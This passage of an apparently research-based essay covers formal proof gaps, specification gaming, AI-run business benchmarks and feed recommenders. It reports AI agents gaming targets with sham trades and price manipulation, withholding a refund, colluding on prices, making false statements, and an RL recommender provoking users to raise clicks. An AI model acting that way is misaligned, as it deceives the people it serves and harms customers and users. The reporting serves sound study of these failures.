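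A correct formal proof can also accompany a paper that claims something else. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. About 45 per cent came with some Lean code, by Xena's estimate, and three papers without any have since been retracted because of a sign error. According to a passage from Xena's post, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mastodon, 290 results have Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

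OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, so these are gaps in the checking rather than false proofs, but they do affect a count of results. Without the 38, about 252 papers, or 35 per cent of the release, have code that might prove the main theorem. Someone has to read each formal statement to confirm that it does.

### The proof in Lean and the proof on paper

Even when the formal theorem is the right one, its proof can differ from the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The polynomial

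*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of this, which factorises *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 that product is −1, although *p*(0) is 1. Asked to write the argument in Lean, the model silently used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. A user who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

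Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one lemma, the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean result needs *m* + 5. The Lean version assumes more, so it doesn't prove the paper's lemma. Elsewhere, the formal proof reaches a different bound by a different argument.

They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. Despite the mismatch, someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down can rely on the Lean proof once experts have confirmed its statement. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma in new work still has to check that lemma.

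Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No program can therefore translate every possible text faithfully. The result has little bearing on any particular text, and people can often settle the important question by reading one formal statement and the definitions it uses. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had done most of that reading before the proof existed.

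### Which theorems are worth proving

A kernel accepts a proof of 1 + 1 = 2 as readily as it would accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so people still have to decide what is worth proving. In August 2026, Claude began writing a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude finished in 11 days, working largely on its own. The formal proof is 13 million lines of code. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had led a project to formalise the theorem since 2024, compiled the code himself. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

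Buzzard's judgement seems reasonable, even for such a large piece of work, because the theorem was already known to be true. A formal proof of it adds certainty, and perhaps reusable parts, but no new fact. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn against translating all of mathematics as fast as possible. They think a careful effort could greatly expand mathematical discovery, while a poor one would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

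New theorems can disappoint mathematicians too. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told NPR that the point of the Navier–Stokes problem was always the understanding behind the answer, not just the answer. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks OpenAI's proof is correct but that the paper "doesn't teach us much" in its present form. Alpöge has admitted that he is not yet an expert in the parts of the Riemann proof that Claude worked out.

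An explanation is also an artifact, but a good one has to anticipate its readers, as persuasive text does. The kernel avoids this difficulty by checking only whether a proof is valid, though validity is only part of what mathematicians want from a proof.

### Verified software

The same method works on programs. A programmer states, as a theorem, what a program must do, and an AI system writes the program along with a proof. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that engineers already use formal verification on chip designs, and that researchers in France have used it to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits.

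A recent example involves zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. An AI system with no special training in theorem proving rewrote it in Lean, passed its tests and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk by Lean's chief architect, presented this in March as a proof "for every possible input". The theorem that de Moura showed in May has a condition: the data must be smaller than 1,024³ bytes, or about a gigabyte. In outline, it states that

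if size(*data*) < 1,024³, then decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*

for every compression level. Few users will mind the size limit, but the theorem also leaves out something they certainly want, which is for the compressed file to be smaller. A "compressor" that copied its input, paired with a "decompressor" that copied it back, would satisfy the same statement. The tests and the original design make that unlikely here. An agent rewarded only for proving the theorem, though, would find copying the easiest solution.

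Each requirement a programmer adds on file size, speed or memory makes cheating harder, but it also has to capture what users need. This is manageable for a compression library, because the requirements mostly concern files and numbers. It is harder for the benefits software, because somebody has to turn legislation into formal rules, and lawyers may disagree about what the legislation means.

### Proofs about the physical world

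Some safety researchers want proofs about what an AI system will do to the world. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" typically have three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system's actions will meet the specification in the model. An operator would let the system act only if the proof passes.

Consider a made-up insulin pump that must never let a patient's blood sugar fall below 4 units. The world model assumes that each unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by at most 2. If the patient starts at 8, the pump can safely give

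(8 − 4) / 2 = 2 units of insulin

and Lean could easily check a proof that this rule always keeps the patient at 4 or above in the model. But if the patient has just been running and each unit lowers blood sugar by 3, the same dose brings it down to 8 − 2 × 3 = 2. The proof is still valid. The assumption about the patient was false, and the kernel had no means of testing it.

The designer could make the world model cautious by assuming the largest drop, 4 per unit, which limits the dose to 1 unit. The patient who has been for a run would then be safe, but other patients would get too little insulin, which is also dangerous. Measurements can narrow the range, but they provide experimental evidence rather than proof.

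Under the three-case definition, proving the theorem about the pump is an output task and keeping the patient well is an outcome task. The world model connects the two, so the guarantee is only as good as the model. Engineers know the relevant behaviour of a chip or a compression library almost exactly. Medicine has useful but rougher models. For a system that sets prices or advises a government, the model would have to predict how people react, and nobody has one accurate enough to support a useful guarantee.

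## Tests that score AI agents on business profit

A model of customers can be good enough for a test even if it is too rough to support a guarantee. In several recent tests, an AI agent runs a simulated business and is scored on the money it ends up with. These are outcome tasks, at least inside the simulation, because a good pricing plan, unlike the sales quote in GDPval, earns nothing unless the simulated customers buy.

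### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives language models a very simple business to run, a vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents.

1. The agent searches the web for popular products and emails wholesalers.
2. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about each company.
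3. The agent orders stock, which arrives a few days later.
4. A second agent stands in for a human worker. It fills the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash.
5. Each day, a formula works out sales from the prices, the weather, the day of the week and the range of products.

The score is the agent's final net worth, which is the sum of its cash, the money still in the machine, and the purchase price of any unsold stock.

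In the 2025 results, which are now dated, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for one person who played for five hours without preparation, but it sold nothing in at least one run. Every model failed in some runs. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent treated an order as delivered before it arrived, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. When the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, the agent tried to contact the FBI. These failures had no clear link to when the model ran out of room for earlier messages, so Backlund and Petersson doubt that limited memory caused them.

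Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, so leftover stock is not counted. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 in a variant where three agents ran competing machines.

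According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in Vending-Bench 2, more than five times Opus 5's balance. Nobody actually achieved that score, and the estimate doesn't account for the rivals Opus 5 faced.

### A software firm over 500 days

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts agents in charge of a much more complicated business, a fictional firm called NovaMind that sells software subscriptions. NovaMind starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the firm's cash after 500 simulated days. If cash falls below zero, the firm is bankrupt and the run ends.

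The agent has 34 tools for setting prices, buying advertising, funding research, negotiating with large customers and posting on social media. It can also search a database of 19 tables and write programs that combine these steps.

The simulator creates individual customers from 26 groups. Each customer has a hidden minimum quality for any given price, and subscribes if the product meets it. The agent has to infer these preferences from who signs up, who cancels and who complains.

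Many decisions take weeks to show their full effect. If the agent cuts customer support, it saves money immediately, but unresolved complaints make customers less satisfied, and some cancel. The firm's reputation also suffers, which reduces new sign-ups, including among related groups of customers. Meanwhile, a competitor may have improved its product and raised customers' expectations, so the agent can't easily tell which change caused the loss.

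Only three of the 16 models ended even their best run with more than the $1 million they started with.

| Model | Bankruptcies in three runs | Cash after best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $0.4 million |
| Rule-based program | – | $15.8 million |

The other 12 models finished their best runs with about $75,000 or less, and four of them went bankrupt in every run. Best runs also overstate what an owner could expect from the leading models, because a real owner would get only one run. Sol's other two firms failed at around day 190, so its average across three runs was about $11.3 million / 3 ≈ $3.8 million.

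The rule-based program beat every model without using a language model. It keeps prices fixed, concentrates advertising and product development on a few groups of customers, and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. But Chen and colleagues chose its settings by trying many combinations in the simulator, while the agents had no practice runs. The result shows that a simple winning policy exists, but it doesn't show that a sensible person would have picked that policy on the first day.

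Better agents used the evidence they had. Fable 5 spent 88 per cent of its development budget on improvements for particular groups of customers, which competitors copy more slowly than general ones. Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in all three runs, spent 11 per cent on such improvements.

Two of the three leaders finished without any customers. Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers partway through its best run, and Sol had none left by day 420. Both kept the cash they had already collected, and the score counts only cash. Fable 5 still had customers, but its plan for the last five weeks cut weekly operating spending from $35,000 to $7,000. That makes sense if the business ends on day 500. An owner who wanted a lasting firm would need a different score, such as the price a buyer would pay for the firm on that day.

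Even when Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, none of the models they tested finished above its starting cash, so the long time span isn't the only difficulty. Removing the competitor made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The software around the model also affects results. Fable 5 and Sol did worse in their makers' own coding products, Claude Code and Codex, where they took far fewer steps per simulated day.

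### Agents against simple programs

Three other tests use different businesses and get quite different results.

In Pan, Lian and colleagues' *Business Arena* (2026), an agent buys goods from suppliers and sells them to businesses in other countries. The suppliers' products and prices come from real listings on Alibaba.com. Fifteen models each ran the business ten times, and 51 per cent of the runs lost money. Several expert-written strategies that used only information available to the agents did better than most models.

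*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse for 180 days. It bases customer demand on sales records from 99 real machines. Its rule-based program, which uses standard formulas for how much stock to hold, beat four of the five models.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), a project of Sakana AI and the Japanese arm of the accounting firm KPMG, simulates a coffee supply chain. Six AI agents run two farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 days. The model being tested runs one roaster, and copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 run the other five firms.

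| Test | Starting money | Best model | Best reference program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | $1 million | $12.6 million (best run) | $15.8 million |
| Business Arena | $80,000 | $188,000 | $436,000 |
| AutoVend | 40,000 yuan | 309,000 yuan | 211,000 yuan |
| CoffeeBench | $7,000 | $15,900 profit | $3,200 profit |

AutoVend and CoffeeBench included newer models, which may partly explain why the best models beat the programs in those two tests. GPT-6.1 Sol beat AutoVend's program in all three of its runs. But designers also put more effort into some programs than others, so the table can't show how fast agents are improving.

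A model can also do well in one business and badly in another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first in CoffeeBench, with about five times the rule-based program's profit, but in AutoVend it finished with about half the rule-based program's assets. It wasted very little stock in AutoVend, but its machines were empty about a quarter of the time.

On CoffeeBench, Sonnet beat GPT-6 Astra, which made about $14,400, by less than Sonnet's own profit typically varied between runs. Both sold coffee at high prices, but Sonnet also offered farmers 15 per cent less than they asked, on average. It paid about $4 a kilogram, while other models paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues describe the resulting advantage as largely a transfer from the farms. That profit is good for the roaster's owner but is a poor measure of how the whole supply chain performed.

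Skill at one part of a job doesn't guarantee a good result either. In Business Arena, Claude Opus 4.8 turned 84 per cent of buyers' enquiries into sales, the highest rate of any model, but made little money overall. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 priced 98 of 142 orders below cost. It also averaged $51,750 in fines for selling in countries where it lacked the required approvals.

### Sales that exist only on paper

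In the main CoffeeBench runs, no tested roaster traded with its rival or sent it a message. Sugiura and colleagues then ran 30-day trials in which they told both roasters to reach $20,000 in revenue or be replaced. They said that profit and everything else were irrelevant, and left the method up to the agent. No model had reached that revenue in 30 days without a target.

To reach its target quickly, GPT-6 Astra proposed on the first day that the two roasters each sell the other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, with payment due in 90 days. Each firm would record $30,000 in revenue and end up with roughly the coffee it started with. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but declined because the revenue would have "no real economic substance".

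Other models often agreed. The table shows how many runs out of three included an inflated trade when Astra ran the first roaster.

| Model running the second roaster | Revenue target | Profit target | Profit target, stock revalued at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The profit target of $8,000 shows why the accounting rules matter. A firm records a profit when it delivers goods, but goods it buys stay on its books at the purchase price until it uses or sells them. In one run, each roaster sold the other a kilogram of unroasted coffee that had cost about $7. The price was $12,000, so each could report a profit of

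12,000 − 7 = $11,993

although neither was any richer. One roaster then turned away real orders from both retailers, because filling them would have used up its $12,000 kilogram and turned the price into an expense.

Revaluing the stock at the end removes the gain, since the firm has to write the kilogram down to its market price. Inflated trades became rare, but two Astra agents found another way to change the scores that the accounting rules produced, by influencing the market price itself. Near the end, they stopped selling their better coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation would accept.

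Adding one sentence to the instructions, either warning of an audit or prohibiting fraud, stopped the inflated trades. The agents then pursued the target by legitimate means, such as selling coffee below cost, which is still bad for a firm that needs to make money.

These trials are good evidence that Astra will exploit a badly chosen target when told that nothing else matters. They are weaker evidence about how it would behave in ordinary business, because the pressure was extreme and each pair had only three runs.

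Vending-Bench 2 instructs agents to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance. TechRadar reports that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters". The model also fixed the price of bottled water with a rival. In the August competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the other agents and soon undercut it.

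It's less clear that misconduct increases profit. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as better behaved than other recent Claude models but much worse at Vending-Bench than Opus 4.7. But many other things changed between the two models, and a few withheld refunds would not explain a large gap. In CoffeeBench, the model that refused every inflated trade under pressure also made the most money in the ordinary runs.

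### What a simulated market can show

A simulator lets researchers run the same market many times and change one decision. Pan and colleagues can save a shop in Business Arena and restart it from the same day with a different model or price, which no real shopkeeper can do. Failed runs also lose only simulated money, which matters when half the runs lose money.

However, the simulated customers have to behave roughly like real ones. *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which describes a simulated company for training agents, warns of "simulator overfitting", where agents learn regularities that hold only in the simulator. AutoVend shows how this could happen even with good data. Its simulator reproduced total sales to within 0.7 per cent on eight weeks of sales records that its designers had set aside. But those comparisons used standard prices, so they didn't test how customers respond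 to price changes, which the designers had chosen.

The simulator multiplies a product's appeal by

(price / standard price)^−ε

where ε is between 2.4 and 3.5, depending on the type of location. A 10 per cent price rise therefore reduces appeal by 20 to 28 per cent. An agent that sets good prices in AutoVend has adapted to those numbers, and real customers may respond quite differently.

Simulated people can also be too easy to fool. Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench because the language model that plays the suppliers can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. In CEO-Bench, they instead use fixed rules for nearly everything. This prevents agents from profiting from such promises, but real suppliers and customers talk, and some try to fool the agent.

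### Project Vend and its successors

Andon Labs set up a real vending kiosk in the Wall Street Journal's office with $1,000 and two AI agents, one to run the kiosk and the other to act as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the business ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was soon ruined. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the Journal's reporters had manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock.

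The kiosk was related to Project Vend, which began in 2025 when Andon Labs installed an AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), Petersson says that after six months the machine was running so well that it became a bit boring, and that he now doubts humans could do much better. He gives no financial accounts to support this, and his company benefits from the claim.

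Andon Labs also had an agent called Vendo buy supplies for a Fortune conference. About 25 of the magazine's journalists sent it requests. It turned down an order backed by a forged letter, so it was harder to fool than the kiosk. But it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. Petersson told Lichtenberg that such agents do well with a single task but struggle with a hundred at once.

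### A shop with a three-year lease

Andon Labs' most ambitious test is Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and told an agent called Luna to make a profit. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that after about two weeks Luna, then running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had hired painters and shop workers. It had also bought far too many candles, listed 1,000 toilet seat covers as merchandise and mismanaged the staff schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days.

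By then the shop had lost $13,000. On 23 April, ABC News reported that Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and taken in $2,000. The difference is also $13,000, so the reported loss may treat all the unsold stock as worthless and leave out rent and wages. Under the original Vending-Bench rule, unsold candles would count at the price Luna paid for them. So even in a real shop, the size of the loss depends a lot on how unsold stock and expenses are counted.

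bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, says Luna estimated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent alone comes to about $250 a day. One employee working eight hours at $22 an hour adds $176, for a total of

250 + 176 = $426

before paying for any goods. The estimate is therefore plausible only if the $500 is what remains of sales after the cost of the stock. Sales of $2,000 in the first two weeks were about $150 a day, far below either reading.

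Luna forecast a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU in *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that this was unlikely. They hoped that better models would make the shop profitable before the lease ran out. In September, five months after the opening, Slashdot relayed a report by the local news site SFGATE, with a headline that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. The report is limited evidence because it rests on one visit, but it gives no sign of the profit Luna predicted.

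The founders say Luna did most of the work after they signed the lease. People have nevertheless helped in several ways:

- Andon Labs obtained the permits, and its staff worked in the shop until Luna hired others.
- Andon Labs legally employs the workers and handles personnel matters, such as their pay when Luna cancels a shift.
- Luna told Sherwood News that a board of advisers at Andon Labs helps with "certain things".
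- In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after a reminder of the lateness policy it had written itself, as Stan reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026).

These safeguards are sensible, especially for the workers. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, reports that Luna made false statements about the shop and monitored its employees. An AI system wrote that summary, so it warrants some caution.

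Publicity also makes the shop's results harder to interpret. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. Some early customers probably came to see the AI rather than to buy candles. Luna concedes in the post *On Running a Real Business* that novelty brings people in only once. Real revenue can therefore be a poor guide to how the same agent would do in an ordinary shop.

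### Skill, feedback and authority

In Leib's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026), the ABC News report, Backlund says Luna knows that it has to buy stock, set reasonable prices and find staff. "She can do all of those tasks individually," he says, but making a profit may need something "more strategic". The shop's random mix of candles, mushroom books and board games fits that explanation. So does the Business Arena shop where Opus 4.8 was good with customers but made little money.

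In the simulations, agents could set every price and spend all the money, and many still did worse than a program with the same powers, so a lack of authority can't explain their failures. Lack of authority might matter more at Andon Market, where Luna controls the stock and prices but didn't choose the expensive location or negotiate the rent.

Slow feedback is part of the problem. Zeng and colleagues point out that the effects of a business decision may not be fully visible for months or years. Some of the gap between agents and rule-based programs also arises because a program's designers can try out many settings in advance, as Chen and colleagues did, while an agent that runs a firm only once never gets that feedback.

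But agents also fail to use feedback they already have. In one AutoVend run, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse held only three units. The simulator rejected all four requests, and the agent corrected its plan. Five days later, it made the same four impossible requests. In 13 of the test's 15 runs, assets grew more slowly late in the run than early on, although Shi and colleagues caution that changes in season and stock may have contributed. Luna seems to have failed in a similar way when it forgot its lateness policy.

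In the simulations, much of the shortfall seems to occur because models lack skill at combining many decisions and remembering what went wrong. The shortfall can be reduced, since GPT-6.1 Sol beat AutoVend's program with the same tools and information as the models that lost to the program. The evidence from Andon Market is much harder to interpret, because nobody knows whether a human manager could have made a profit there. Andon Labs could find out more by having a person run a similar shop nearby with the same budget and rent, but with only one shop each, luck could easily decide the result.

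## Recommender systems trained on what users do next

Social media companies have scored AI systems on real people's behaviour for far longer than Andon Labs has, and on a much larger scale. A feed ranker, the program that decides which posts a user sees first, outputs an ordered list. An editor could judge that list by reading it, but platforms score it by what users do next, such as whether they click, keep watching, reply or return the next day. A list that nobody looked at would score nothing, so ranking a feed is an outcome task.

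### How a feed chooses its posts

A platform can't run its most expensive models on every post it holds, so it works in stages:

1. A fast program gathers candidates. In the simulated feed of *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026), they come from three pools: recent posts by accounts the user follows, posts that are popular with everyone, and posts that similar users liked.
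2. A larger model predicts what this user would do with each candidate. Some predictions are probabilities, such as the chance of a reply, and others are quantities, such as seconds of viewing.
3. A formula multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Posts with the highest totals go first.
4. The platform records what the user does, and trains the next version of the model on it.

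Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, describe the version that Meta runs on Instagram's main feed. Its late ranking stage takes a few hundred candidates each time someone loads the feed. Leaving aside some terms that the real system multiplies together, each candidate *c* gets the score

*s*(*c*) = *w*₁*p*₁(*c*) + *w*₂*p*₂(*c*) + …

where each *p* is a predicted response, such as a like, a comment, a save or time spent, and each *w* is its weight.

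The weights can matter more than the predictions. In the made-up feed below, a like has a weight of 1 and a minute of viewing has a weight of 0.2. A reply has a weight of 1 at first and then 27, or 27 times the weight of a like. That is the largest ratio that *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives for X, formerly Twitter.

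| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Expected minutes | Score, reply weight 1 | Score, reply weight 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe video | 0.20 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Friend's photo | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Political argument | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.23 |

The argument moves from last place to first, although there is only a 4 per cent chance that the user will reply to it.

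Meta sets Instagram's weights using software that tests different values on live traffic and searches for those that do best on a few top-level metrics. Users' behaviour therefore shapes the feed both when the model learns to predict the next like or comment and when the software picks the weights.

Platforms also judge corrections to a ranker by what users do next. On Instagram, much of the predicted chance that a user will like a post reflects how often that user likes posts in general, rather than the post itself (the prediction's rank correlation with the user's past rate is 0.69). Chen and colleagues keep the prediction but add a separately weighted term for how far it exceeds the user's usual rate. They judge each such term in a live randomised experiment, and they report that launches elsewhere at Meta have increased visits and daily users. LinkedIn also judges new rankers by user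 behaviour. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's new model raised time spent by 2.10 per cent, and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52 per cent.

### One click or thirty

A ranker trained only to predict a user's next response isn't rewarded for making the user easier to please later. The design YouTube published in 2016 was trained this way and ranked videos by how long the user was predicted to watch each one. In 2019, Google researchers described live tests on YouTube of reinforcement learning, which also credits a recommendation for what the user does later.

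*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates what such a system might learn. The simulated recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user begins with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking any other. Posts from the opposing side annoy users, which raises their chance of clicking their own side's posts to a maximum of 75 per cent.

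A one-step recommender that knew these odds would show this user nothing but left-wing posts, for an expected 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Suppose, for illustration, that ten right-wing posts are enough to bring the user to the limit. Showing those ten first and 20 left-wing posts afterwards gives

10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.75 = 16 clicks

so a system that counts all 30 posts gains by provoking the user first.

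The recommender learned roughly this plan for every type of user except the centrist. With a left-wing user, it spent the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on, and most of the second quarter showing right-wing posts that the user rarely clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations did not change users' preferences.

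They built the provocation effect into their five simulated users, basing it loosely on studies of polarisation, and they say it is greatly simplified. They also chose a small-scale learning method that is certain to find the best plan eventually. Their experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can find such an effect if one exists, but gives no evidence that real users are as easy to influence in this way.

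In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect to see. Some tastes also made users more predictable, and so easier to engage. In the table below, the middle column gives users' engagement with the items they chose, and the last column scores the same items by users' initial tastes.

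| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The recommender trained with reinforcement learning got the most engagement. It had shifted most users to similar tastes, and it then showed them items that they would not have valued at all at the start. The one-step recommender shifted users in the same direction, but less far, even though its training did not reward this. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change users' tastes, and they warn that this would not happen in every real setting.

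### Selection can bring long-term effects back

Training a recommender to consider only one step at a time is a precaution that another part of training can undo. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained 20 simple news recommenders in parallel, each learning only from the latest click. Every ten steps, they replaced the four least accurate recommenders with copies of the four most accurate.

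No single recommender had information about the long-term effects of its choices. But one that happened to make its users more predictable was more accurate at selection, so more copies of it survived. Recommenders trained with selection became accurate sooner than those trained without it, and they also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster.

In the simulation, seeing a topic always makes a user more interested in it, so some drift was inevitable and only the extra drift counts as evidence. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the recommenders between separate groups of users, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in two tiny test problems but failed in the news simulation.

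Instagram's search for better weights is also a selection process applied on top of one-step predictions. It has much less scope to find this kind of influence, because it adjusts a limited set of weights, while Krueger and colleagues' method copies whole networks. Still, if some combination of weights kept people coming back by changing their tastes, nothing in the search would reject it. Meta's published description doesn't show whether this has happened.

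### What feeds do to real users

Field studies have found clearer effects on what people see than on what they think. The review *Consensus or conflict?* reaches a similar conclusion about polarisation and adds that results vary by platform and method.

The best evidence on the content of a feed comes from comparing it with a chronological list. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Each user rated the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranker would have shown them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed, in random order and without being told which list each tweet came from. The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary.

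| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

The last row matters most because participants said they wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They judged each tweet right after reading it, so the study can't show whether any change in feeling lasted.

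Replies may be part of the reason. Epstein and colleagues compared the values that 715 American X users said they held with the values expressed in their feeds in autumn 2024. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts that the ranker promoted from those accounts ran slightly against users' values, with a correlation of −0.15, and more so for Democrats than Republicans. In a repeat of the study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

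People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but replied to a more mixed set. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which users argue with posts they dislike, the ranker counts those replies as interest, and it then shows them more such posts. The loop is plausible, but they haven't tested whether it causes the mismatch, and their records of individual engagement with labelled posts come from only 149 people. Facebook may have had a similar problem earlier. It announced that it would favour "deeper" engagement such as comments, and Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* that posts about the other political side were especially likely to attract comments and angry reactions.

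Other audits measure exposure without surveying users. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 experiments with automated accounts that began by watching either Democratic or Republican videos. Over 27 weeks and more than 280,000 recommendations, the two groups got systematically different mixes of partisan content. The experiments show a skew in what TikTok served, but not its effect on voters, because automated accounts have no opinions to change.

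The experiments that measure opinions seem to conflict. In a 2023 study run with Meta, Andrew Guess and colleagues recruited more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram. They randomly moved some to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election, while the rest kept their usual ranked feeds. They found no significant effect on affective polarisation, which is how much people dislike the other party. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days, moving posts hostile to the other party up or down. This shifted people's feelings about that party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Milli and colleagues add that moving such posts down didn't reduce likes or shares.

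The two results can be reconciled. Guess and colleagues replaced the whole ranking, which changed many things at once, and some of the effects could have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues changed the ranking of only the kind of post most likely to affect the feelings they measured.

A third experiment points to another explanation. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), randomly assigned X users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the ranked feed made people's views on some policies and news events more conservative, while switching away from it had no comparable effect. Neither change affected how much people disliked the other party. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. An experiment that turns a ranker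 off can therefore miss earlier effects of the ranker that persist.

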